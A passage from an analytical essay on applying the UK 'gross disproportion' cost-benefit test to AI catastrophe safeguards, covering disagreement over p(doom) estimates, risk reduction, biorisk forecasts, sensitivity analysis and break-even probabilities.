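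The usual reply is that a decision-maker who refuses to name a probability still acts on one. If F is 10, a developer who leaves out the $1 billion safeguard is acting as though p were below 0.125%. Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, similarly argues that replacing percentages with words leaves a judgement just as uncertain and makes it harder for others to understand. An engineer might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Mars by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach Pluto, while thinking Pluto much less likely.

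People already use probabilities of this kind in other fields. *How do we make uncertainty usable* gives the example of bankruptcy. A particular company cannot go bankrupt often enough for anyone to measure a frequency, but people who deal with it still have to put a number on the risk. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) adds that numerical forecasts make people accountable, since others can check who has predicted AI progress well.

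This reply is correct, but the developer's decision implies a limit only on the absolute risk reduction, p multiplied by r, not on p alone. A developer who thinks catastrophe quite likely might still reject the safeguard because they doubt it would work. The implied number also need not be reasonable. As the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, the theory behind subjective probabilities requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another but not to match reality.

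Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of probability estimates that no one can justify to the public. They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they accept that forecasts may help companies. Under the gross disproportion test, a company makes the assessment and a regulator can enforce it. A developer could therefore cite their essay against a regulator who imposes a particular probability, but not as a reason to ignore catastrophe in its own assessment.

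They recommend that governments choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. For a safeguard whose only benefit is preventing catastrophe, the second condition gives the same result as setting p close to zero. A reader commenting on the essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

A single probability also does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the visible sides. But the die could have as few as one starred side or as many as four. Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that catastrophe will happen, their certainty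 that it won't, and their ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In both cases the evidence for catastrophe is a third as strong as the evidence against it, but the second expert reports almost total ignorance.

Alexander agrees that a probability does not measure knowledge. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask. The inequality includes p but not the evidence behind it, so it treats Lohn's two experts alike. An assessor who wants to treat them differently has to do so outside the calculation.

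Where no one can test the competing hypotheses, HSE's guidance makes expert judgement "paramount", but confidence in that judgement depends on how the assessor selected the experts and controlled for bias. An organised survey with a known method of recruitment could meet these conditions but a figure from an interview with a chief executive could not, so the second premise is true of only some published estimates.

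### What the disproportion factor can absorb

Large uncertainty about probability is normal in industrial safety. HSE warns its inspectors that the estimated frequency of an accident may be wrong by "an order of magnitude or more", yet they still reach verdicts, partly because the disproportion factor, F, leaves a margin for error. Suppose a measure's cost equals its estimated benefit and F is 10. Even if the true probability is a tenth of the estimate, the cost is no more than ten times the real benefit, so the duty-holder must still adopt the measure.

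A factor of 10 is too small to cover a hundredfold disagreement in this way, but some sets of estimates differ by less. For the safeguard in the example, the range of contested costs depends heavily on which estimates the assessor may use.

| Estimates the assessor may use | Range of p | Contested cost band (F from 2 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Any published figure | 0.0001% to 99.99% | $160,000 to $800 billion |
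| The example's round figures | 0.1% to 10% | $160 million to $80 billion |
| Like-for-like group medians for 2030 | 0.01% to 0.47% | $16 million to $3.8 billion |
| Like-for-like group medians for 2050 | 0.73% to 6% | $1.2 billion to $48 billion |

An assessor who may cite anyone's estimate can justify either verdict for almost any safeguard. With the group medians for 2050, the band's width is only about 40 times its lower end, and the $1 billion safeguard falls just below the band, so the developer would have to adopt it whichever group was right. With the medians for 2030, the safeguard falls inside the band. If the assessor excludes the superforecasters' 0.01% from 2022, then under every remaining median the developer may leave the safeguard out if the factor F is 2 and must adopt it if F is 10.

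The third premise is therefore true of individual estimates. It is also true of group estimates for the next few years if the assessor includes the old estimates, but it is doubtful for group estimates over longer periods.

### Whether anything selects among the estimates

One obvious way to choose between the groups is to compare their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with domain experts on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers by mid-2025, and found that they did equally well overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that if policymakers used either group's figures, they should use the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters outperform subject experts. The tournament's results don't support that preference,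 although 38 short-range questions are a weak test of forecasts for 2100.

Knowledge of the subject is another possible criterion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. If they are less worried because they don't know the arguments for worrying, an assessor should give their estimates less weight. But people who already find those arguments convincing are more likely to study them, so the same result could appear even if the arguments were bad.

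Neither criterion selects a single estimate, but it is easier to find principled reasons to exclude some. An assessor can reject an estimate that covers the wrong event or period, or one whose author did not explain how the experts were chosen. HSE also expects a risk analysis to use "cautious best estimates", which rules out searching the literature for the lowest number. An assessor still could not use these reasons to choose between careful estimates of 1% and 5%. The fourth premise is right that nothing identifies the correct probability, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that an assessor may use any of the estimates, which is false.

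### If severity has no limit

A rival worry is that the test is too decisive because it always requires the safeguard. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE gives extra weight to hazards that could affect future generations, and human extinction would prevent all those generations from existing. If the loss is infinite, any safeguard that reduces its probability has an infinite benefit. The developer would have to adopt it at any cost, and it would no longer matter whether p was one in a million or one in ten.

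Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, acknowledge that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make its severity "appear to be infinite" in a conventional risk assessment. They think ALARP eases the problem, because it allows whoever is responsible for the risk to stop when further reductions would be grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so ALARP helps only if the assessor first puts a limit on the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning from an infinite loss to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice.

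Capping N and V removes the infinity. If N can't exceed the 8 billion people now alive and V is $10 million, the largest possible loss is $80 quadrillion. The example uses a tenth of that, $8 quadrillion, which is roughly seventy times the world's annual output. At that value and a factor of 2, the developer must adopt the $1 billion safeguard if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 16 million. The test now allows the developer to omit a safeguard, but only one whose effect is too small for anyone to measure.

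The $8 quadrillion figure is also open to doubt, because V comes from the value of small reductions in individual risk, and humanity could not pay seventy years' output to save a tenth of its members. If the assessor capped the total loss at $100 trillion, a little less than one year's output, every benefit in the example would be 80 times smaller. The $1 billion safeguard would then be only just compulsory at a probability of 10% and a disproportion factor of 10, and the developer could leave it out at 1%. The cap therefore affects the verdict about as much as the probability does. Unless a regulator fixes the cap in advance, the assessor has to choose that too.

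Economists can avoid multiplying V by the population if they ask what share of its consumption a society would give up, since that share cannot exceed 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes this approach. In its model, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the danger, even if the risk were about 1%, an estimate its authors attribute to Yann LeCun and place at the very bottom of the range among AI experts. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that the economist Jones, using a different method, found it worthwhile to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on averting catastrophic risk from AI.

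### Where real safeguards fall

Those results suggest that some decisions about AI risk do not depend on who is right about the probability, but others clearly do. In the same model from *The Economics of p(doom)*, if transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, society should develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Many published estimates lie on either side of that limit, so people who agree that society should spend heavily on safety could still disagree about whether it should build the technology.

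It is harder to say where a particular safeguard falls, because estimates of what we would give up for real safeguards are much scarcer than estimates of p. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, comes closest to estimating that loss. He models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, and he measures the loss from additional safety research as the service customers forgo. In his main scenario, customers forgo 11.5% of the service they would have received over 18 months of rapid progress, equivalent to about two months of average service.

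In return, the probability of a permanent loss of control over AI falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of the actual risk. He mainly asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capabilities research, and the answer is the same at both levels of danger. So a company that has already decided how much to sacrifice for safety can sometimes choose the best way to do it without settling p.

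In Gan's scenario the extra research removes between about 30% and 45% of the risk, whereas the safeguard in the $1 billion example removes 0.001%. Removing 1% would be enough to take the example out of dispute. The contested cost band would then run from $160 billion to $80 trillion, and the developer would have to spend the $1 billion at every probability estimate from 0.1% to 10%. Raising r from 0.001% to 1% moves the band a thousandfold, while the highest probability in the example is only a hundred times the lowest. The fifth premise is therefore true only of safeguards that are expensive for the share of the risk they remove.

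## From the probability of catastrophe to the risk a safeguard removes

The calculations for the $1 billion safeguard varied only the baseline probability p and the disproportion factor F. They used the same value of r, the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, for everyone. In practice, people who disagree about p will often disagree about r too, and the gross disproportion test depends on the absolute risk reduction, which is p times r.

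Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and a safeguard lowers it to 9%. The relative risk reduction is 10%, and the absolute risk reduction is one percentage point. If the chance were only 0.1%, the same relative reduction would give an absolute reduction of 0.01 percentage points, and the most the developer could be required to spend would be a hundred times smaller.

Since r cannot exceed 100%, the absolute reduction can be anywhere from zero to p. A safeguard can therefore be omitted without any estimate of r if p is so low that the cost would be grossly disproportionate even to removing the whole risk. However high p is, it cannot by itself show that a safeguard is required, because the safeguard might not work.

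### Why one developer removes only part of the risk

A safeguard might stop half the harm that a developer's own models would cause and still have little effect on the world's risk. Three quantities account for the difference:

**r = s × e × (1 − d)**

where

- s is the share of the world's risk that comes through this developer's models;
- e is the share of that risk which the safeguard stops;
- d is the share of the stopped harm that happens anyway by another route.

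If s is 20%, e is 50% and d is 80%, then r is 2%. The $1 billion safeguard has an r of 0.001%, so with the same s and d it would have to stop only 1/4,000 of the risk from the developer's own models.

The value of d depends on the kind of catastrophe. Someone refused help with a biological weapon can try a rival's model, use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, or do without AI. For this kind of misuse, d may be close to 100%. If the danger is that a particular model escapes human control, stopping that model does not send it elsewhere, although a rival may later build a similar one. The safeguard could even raise the world's risk if it drove customers to a more careless company. Similarly, if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities and others do not, the world may still be at risk, according to MIT's summary of the Delphi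 survey.

The share e also varies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), how well a measure works may depend on the model and on how the developer makes it available. For example, a filter on a company's servers does nothing once someone runs a downloaded copy of the model without it.

### How r can narrow or widen the disagreement

The two camps in the adversarial collaboration ended with median probabilities of 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. The absolute risk reductions could differ by a much smaller or much larger factor, as these invented values of r show.

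| | p | r | Absolute risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist who doubts the safeguard | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Optimist who trusts the safeguard | 0.12% | 10% | 0.012% |
| Pessimist who trusts the safeguard | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Optimist who doubts the safeguard | 0.12% | 0.1% | 0.00012% |

The pessimist who doubts the safeguard and the optimist who trusts it differ by a factor of only 1.7 in their estimates of the risk it removes, well within the range of the disproportion factor. If the pessimist trusts the safeguard and the optimist doubts it, their estimates differ by a factor of about 17,000.

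For a larger group, the result depends on the correlation between views of p and views of r. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the variance of the absolute risk reduction, measured in orders of magnitude, is

**σ² = σₚ² + σᵣ² + 2ρσₚσᵣ**

where σₚ and σᵣ are the standard deviations of p and r in orders of magnitude and ρ is the correlation between them. Disagreement about r narrows the overall spread only if ρ is below −σᵣ/(2σₚ). If people differ as much about r as about p, the correlation must be more strongly negative than −0.5. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude for each and no correlation, the absolute reduction has a standard deviation of about 1.4 orders of magnitude. It falls to about 0.4 if the correlation is −0.9.

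A correlation could plausibly run in either direction. Someone who thinks advanced AI is inherently hard to control may give a high p and expect most safeguards to fail. Someone else may give an equally high p because they think companies are careless, and expect simple precautions to help a lot. Optimists can differ in the same way. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures. A forecaster with that view has already counted the effect of those measures in p, and may think an extra safeguard today would add little.

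### Evidence from the Delphi survey

The Delphi survey is one of the few sources that give probabilities both with and without precautions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked the experts for one set of estimates that assumed no new precautions and another that assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments. Dividing the fall in the average probability of catastrophe by the starting figure gives an implied r.

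| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

For these five risks, the implied r varies only by a factor of 1.5. Across all 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues found that probabilities tended to fall most, in absolute terms, when they started high. They suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce or may know of measures already under way, or that a high number has more room to fall. They could not distinguish between these explanations using their survey.

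These comparisons are between risks, though, and the test requires comparing different people's estimates. An average r of 44% could come from experts who all say 44%, or from some who say 90% and others who say close to 0%. The experts may also have had different policies in mind, because Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring them. The measures were also to be taken by companies and governments around the world, so the implied r is far higher than one developer could expect to achieve.

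Gan's model weakly suggests that p and r move in opposite directions, because the same extra safety research removes a larger share of the risk when the starting probability is lower. The research lowers a 25% probability by 11 percentage points and a 75% probability by 24, so the reductions are closer together than the starting probabilities. But he built that relationship from assumptions about how research reduces risk, and it is not evidence of what people believe.

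### Safeguards against engineered epidemics

The most direct estimates of what AI safeguards might achieve concern a smaller catastrophe. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how their estimates would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, acquired particular abilities, and if companies and governments took particular precautions.

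| Scenario | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The precautions lower the median from 1.25% to 0.4%, an absolute reduction of 0.85 percentage points and a relative reduction of 68%. If we count only 100,000 deaths and value each at the example's $10 million, the benefit is about $8.5 billion a year.

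No single developer could deliver that reduction. The precautions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included a requirement that frontier models be proprietary, protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and laws in major economies requiring companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* likewise concludes that no single intervention is enough, and names model safeguards and DNA screening as two critical points for stopping an attack.

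The difference between two medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts estimate the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the precautions lower their estimates to 0.9%, 0.1% and 2.9%. The group's median falls by 1.1 percentage points, from 2% to 0.9%, although two of the three experts think the precautions remove only 0.1 percentage points. An assessor should calculate the difference for each expert and then see how those differences vary.

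Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how much risk AI could add by helping individuals or very small groups engineer a virus. His model multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the chances that they could make a virus, would try, would escape detection and would start an epidemic, and by the number of deaths. If AI gave strong help with laboratory work and planning, without safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, which is roughly the maximum benefit of AI safeguards against this kind of attack.

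Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. The median expert put expected deaths at 5,000 a year without the new AI abilities and 7,000 with them. The experts were more pessimistic than Righetti about the baseline risk, but their medians imply that AI would add only 2,000 deaths, a sixth of his figure. Anyone who judged the value of AI safeguards by the baseline risk would wrongly conclude that they are worth more on the experts' figures than on Righetti's.

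The reviewers were also very unsure of their own answers. Their typical 90% ranges covered about two orders of magnitude for the probability of an epidemic and three for expected deaths, much more than the differences between the groups.

Because Righetti's model multiplies its inputs, the effect of a safeguard that lowers one input depends on the values of the others. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to attack rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A safeguard that keeps the success rate low therefore prevents many more expected deaths when more graduates are willing to attack, so r has no single value for that safeguard.

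### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast gives the probability of catastrophe in futures where a safeguard exists. The test needs the change in probability that adopting the safeguard would cause, which can be quite different.

Suppose half of all possible futures contain alarming AI incidents and half do not. Without a safeguard, the chance of catastrophe is 10% in futures with incidents and 1% in the rest. The safeguard halves the risk in both, but governments require it in 80% of the futures with incidents and only 20% of the others. Catastrophe then occurs in 4.1% of the futures with the safeguard and 2.8% of those without it. A forecaster who estimated both conditional probabilities correctly would make the safeguard look harmful, even though it halves the risk. The comparison can also overstate a safeguard's benefit, since governments that adopt one may take other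 precautions that reduce the risk too.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents conditional forecasts by AI models as a way to study how policy affects catastrophic risk. Its launch white paper includes what the institute calls preliminary forecasts for different policy scenarios. AIRO's forecasts about AI capabilities show why such results are hard to interpret. Each model forecast how the best AI system would score on a capabilities index in March 2027. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. More capable AI may itself be more dangerous, but a high score would also be a sign of heavy investment and intense competition, which could separately add to the risk. A policy that held back capabilities without changing the investment or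 competition might not remove all the extra risk.

Forecasters often choose conditional questions to help them estimate a risk, rather than to measure how much a safeguard would reduce it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for the questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk. A METR report that an AI system could copy itself might change many forecasts, but suppressing the report would not reduce the risk.

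Researchers can reduce the problem by asking forecasters to compare two worlds that are identical until a coin toss decides whether the safeguard is adopted. The 2025 epidemic study partly did this, because it specified how many non-experts could make influenza before asking about precautions. But forecasters might still have taken a DNA-screening law as a sign that governments would also handle an outbreak well.

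A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning people to groups by chance, but it can measure only what happens in the trial. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with access to LLMs and the internet and 6.6% of those with the internet alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecasts were 27% for the group with LLMs and 12% for the group without.

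Estimating how skill in a laboratory affects deaths in an epidemic still requires judgement. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial in which LLMs raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. On those figures, a safeguard that prevented the whole increase in the success rate would remove a little over half of the risk.

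### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A model's marginal risk depends on which other models the baseline includes. Suppose the epidemic study's 0.3% is the annual risk without AI help and its 1.25% is the risk when capable models are widely available. Suppose also that rivals' models would keep the risk at 1.21% if one developer withheld its model.

| Baseline | Risk without the model | Risk with the model | Marginal risk |
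|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.95 percentage points |
| Rivals' models available | 1.21% | 1.25% | 0.04 percentage points |

A safeguard that removed all of the marginal risk would have a benefit of $9.5 billion a year on the first baseline and $400 million on the second, again counting 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. With a disproportion factor of 2, a developer would have to adopt the safeguard at a cost of $1 billion a year on the first baseline but not on the second, even though the probability of an epidemic is the same in both cases.

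The answer also depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) showed that LLMs can let people with little bioscience training perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. In Active Site's laboratory, LLMs gave novices no measurable advantage over using the internet. An assessor could cite either result as the "uplift" from AI.

A decision about one safeguard should compare the world with the safeguard to the same world without it. Rivals' models belong on both sides, so the developer in the example should use the second baseline. But if every developer does this, all of them may leave out safeguards that would be worth having together. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one. The risk stays at 1.25% until the last developer adopts the safeguard, then falls by 0.85 percentage points to 0.4%.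 If each safeguard costs $1 billion a year, all ten cost $10 billion and bring a benefit of $8.5 billion. With a disproportion factor of 2, the group would have to adopt them, yet any developer acting alone could correctly show that its own safeguard would remove no risk.

### How little anyone knows about the spread

Most surveys of AI catastrophe measure how far people differ about p. Researchers who wanted to measure how far people differ about the absolute risk reduction would have to ask each person for the probability with and without a named safeguard, then report the difference between each person's two answers. The 2025 epidemic study comes closest, but it concerns a package of precautions and a catastrophe thousands of times smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity. Researchers still disagree about the methods too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues,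 September 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out what the field has yet to resolve about rigorous quantitative models of AI risk.

Forecasters can disagree widely even on a more concrete question. Before they learned the result of Active Site's trial, the middle half of the forecasters gave probabilities from 0.005% to 1% for a major outbreak in 2028, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed substantially after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, by contrast, eight weeks of argument had little effect. This suggests that measuring what safeguards do might reduce disagreement even if debating p does not.

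The test depends on how widely estimates of the risk a safeguard removes differ, and for AI catastrophe as a whole that spread is unknown. In the $1 billion example, the top of the contested cost band was 500 times the bottom because everyone agreed on r. Suppose estimates of r also differed a hundredfold. The ratio could then be as low as 5 if people with higher estimates of p had lower estimates of r, or as high as 50,000 if they had higher estimates of both.

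## What sensitivity analysis can settle

Sensitivity analysis means changing one or more inputs to a calculation and seeing how the result changes. An assessor who can't say how probable a catastrophe is, or how much of the risk a safeguard removes, can use it to find out whether the verdict depends on those values. If the developer would have to adopt the safeguard at every plausible value of an input, nobody needs to settle that input's true value. If the verdict changes within the plausible range, the input is worth arguing about.

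### What HSE asks for

In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE tells duty-holders to do a sensitivity analysis, particularly if they are using the cost-benefit analysis to argue that further measures are not reasonably practicable. Duty-holders often know little about key inputs, such as how often an accident will happen and how many people it will kill. Varying these inputs lets an inspector check whether the duty-holder's assumptions are suitably cautious. HSE thinks a more robust result can carry more weight in an ALARP decision.

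The nuclear regulator, ONR, asks for the same thing in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, which it reissued in October 2025. HSE has been reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, most of which date from 2001, but does not intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk.

The 2004 draft checklist from UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, has a more exact rule. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. A cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to leave a measure out, unless the duty-holder has already used the extreme value for the input.

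The checklist's example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 240. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year over 25 years, so eliminating it is worth £8,200, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises the spending limit to £82,000. A measure costing £100,000 is over that limit, but if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3, it would have to cost more than £246,000 to be convincingly over.

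Pipeline operators routinely face borderline cases. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) includes an invented example in which an operator considers laying protective slabs over 300 metres of rural pipeline. The slabs would cost 10.1 times the benefit, just above the factor of 10 that UKOPA recommends. UKOPA calls this result "borderline" and tells the operator to check that every assumption errs on the side of safety before deciding against the slabs. Replacing the pipe with a thicker one would cost 24.9 times the benefit, which UKOPA treats as grossly disproportionate. Under the 2004 rule, even that result would not be compelling if the inputs might be wrong by a factor of 3, because 24.9 is about 2.5 times 10.

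### Varying one input, then several

The simplest method is to change one input at a time. *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office on estimating the cost of public programmes, describes five steps. The analyst lists the inputs to test, recalculates the result with one input at a low and a high value, records the effect, repeats this for each of the other inputs, and compares the results to see which input matters most.

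For the $1 billion safeguard, suppose the assessor starts with a probability of 1%, a disproportion factor of 3, a value of $10 million per life and a relative risk reduction of 0.001%. The developer can then be required to spend at most $2.4 billion.

| Input changed | New value | Spending ceiling | The $1 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $2.4 billion | required |
| Disproportion factor (F) | 2 | $1.6 billion | required |
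| Value of preventing a fatality (V) | $5 million | $1.2 billion | required |
| Baseline probability (p) | 0.1% | $240 million | not required |
| Relative risk reduction (r) | 0.0001% | $240 million | not required |

The verdict stays the same with either the lower factor or the lower value of life. With both, the ceiling falls to $800 million and the developer may leave the safeguard out. Changing one input at a time cannot reveal this, so a careful assessor also tries combinations. A grid shows every combination of two inputs, here with F held at 3 and V at $10 million.

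| Baseline probability | Ceiling if r = 0.0001% | Ceiling if r = 0.001% | Ceiling if r = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $24 million | $240 million | $2.4 billion |
| 1% | $240 million | $2.4 billion | $24 billion |
| 10% | $2.4 billion | $24 billion | $240 billion |

The developer must adopt the safeguard in six of the nine cases. That count is not evidence that adopting it is right, because it depends on which rows the assessor included. A row for a probability of 0.01% would add three cases in which the developer may leave the safeguard out, making the count six of twelve.

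### The break-even probability

Instead of trying one value of p after another, the assessor can calculate the value at which the verdict changes. This is the break-even probability:

**p\* = C ÷ (F × V × N × r)**

For the $1 billion safeguard, V × N × r is $80 billion. With F at 3, which lies between HSE's factors for low and high risks to the public, the break-even probability is

$1 billion ÷ (3 × $80 billion) = 0.42%.

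The developer must adopt the safeguard if p is above 0.42% and may leave it out if p is below. The assessor therefore only has to decide whether p is above or below 0.42%, which is easier than estimating p. Someone undecided between 2% and 20% can't give a useful single estimate, but can be sure that the safeguard is required, because both figures are above 0.42%.

The break-even value of p depends on the other inputs. It falls from 0.63% when F is 2 to 0.13% when F is 10. With F at 3, using HSE's lower value of preventing a fatality raises it to roughly 1.3%. People who disagree about r as well as p can each multiply their own p by their own r and compare the result with the break-even absolute risk reduction, which is 1 in 24 million when F is 3 and V is $10 million.

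### Which estimates fall on each side

The next table shows each group's median probability that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity, divided by the break-even probability of 0.42%. A number above 1 means the developer must adopt the safeguard.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters (2022) | 0.02 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| XPT AI experts (2022) | 0.84 | 12 | 29 |
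| LEAP experts (2026) | 0.72 | 4.8 | 12 |
| AIRO models (2026) | 1.1 | 14 | 30 |

If the safeguard would remove 0.001% of the risk over the whole period to 2050 or 2100, the test requires it at all four groups' medians. The superforecasters' median for 2050, 0.73%, is the closest to the threshold. If every death came in 2050, discounting the benefit at HSE's 1.5% a year would be equivalent to lowering that probability to about 0.51%, which is still above the threshold. A factor of 2 and discounting together would put it below.

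The test requires a safeguard that works only until 2030 if p is the AI models' median estimate, but not if p is any of the other three groups' estimates. Two of those three put the safeguard close enough to the limit for the rule in UKOPA's checklist to matter. On the LEAP experts' 0.3%, the safeguard costs 4.2 times its benefit, which is 1.4 times the limit of 3. The 2022 AI experts' estimate gives a ratio even closer to the limit. If p could be wrong by a factor of 3, a developer would need an estimate below about 0.14% to make a compelling case for leaving the safeguard out. The 2022 superforecasters' 0.01% is low enough. So is the 0.08% that the LEAP experts gave for a world in which AI progresses slowly, but the developer would then have to defend the assumption of slow progress.

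Estimates of other events need their own break-even probabilities. Extinction would kill ten times as many people as the catastrophe in the example, so if the safeguard removed the same share of that risk, the break-even probability would fall from 0.42% to 0.042%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is nine times that, so comparing it with 0.42% would wrongly put it just below break-even. The median sceptic's estimate in the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% by 2100, would also be above break-even if the catastrophes in that study killed nearly everyone. Discounting would remove that margin if all the deaths came in 2100.

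The safety leaders' estimates start at 5%, but they include outcomes in which humans lose control and nobody dies. If only one in ten of the outcomes they cover killed a tenth of humanity, the lowest estimate would still imply a 0.5% chance of that many deaths. So the gap between these estimates and the LEAP experts' estimates for 2050 or 2100, though it looks large, doesn't change the test's result for this safeguard.

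### Simulation and Jones's estimate of total spending

A simulation varies all the uncertain inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a distribution, meaning a range of values and how likely each is. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for every input and calculates the result. The output is the share of draws that give each verdict.

The fullest example for AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. He then notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. These figures don't show how much to spend, because they leave out how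 well the spending works.

Jones's model adds this. A typical person has an income y and chooses how much of it, x, to spend on reducing the risk. Human extinction either happens or does not at the end of a single period, which lasts ten years in the main case. The person chooses x to maximise

**u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V**

where u is the benefit of what the person consumes now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after the spending, β discounts the future, and V here stands for the value of the person's remaining life if humanity survives. The best choice is the point at which giving up another dollar of consumption costs the person exactly as much as the extra chance of survival is worth. The risk depends on spending as follows:

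**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)**

The risk without spending is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it. In the main case, according to Jones's August 2025 slides, that would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%.

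In Jones's main case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones then changed one input at a time.

| Input | Main case | Low value and best spending | High value and best spending | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% of GDP | 2%: 23.2% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of risk that spending can remove | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% | 0% to 100% |
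| Removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% | 5 to 20 |

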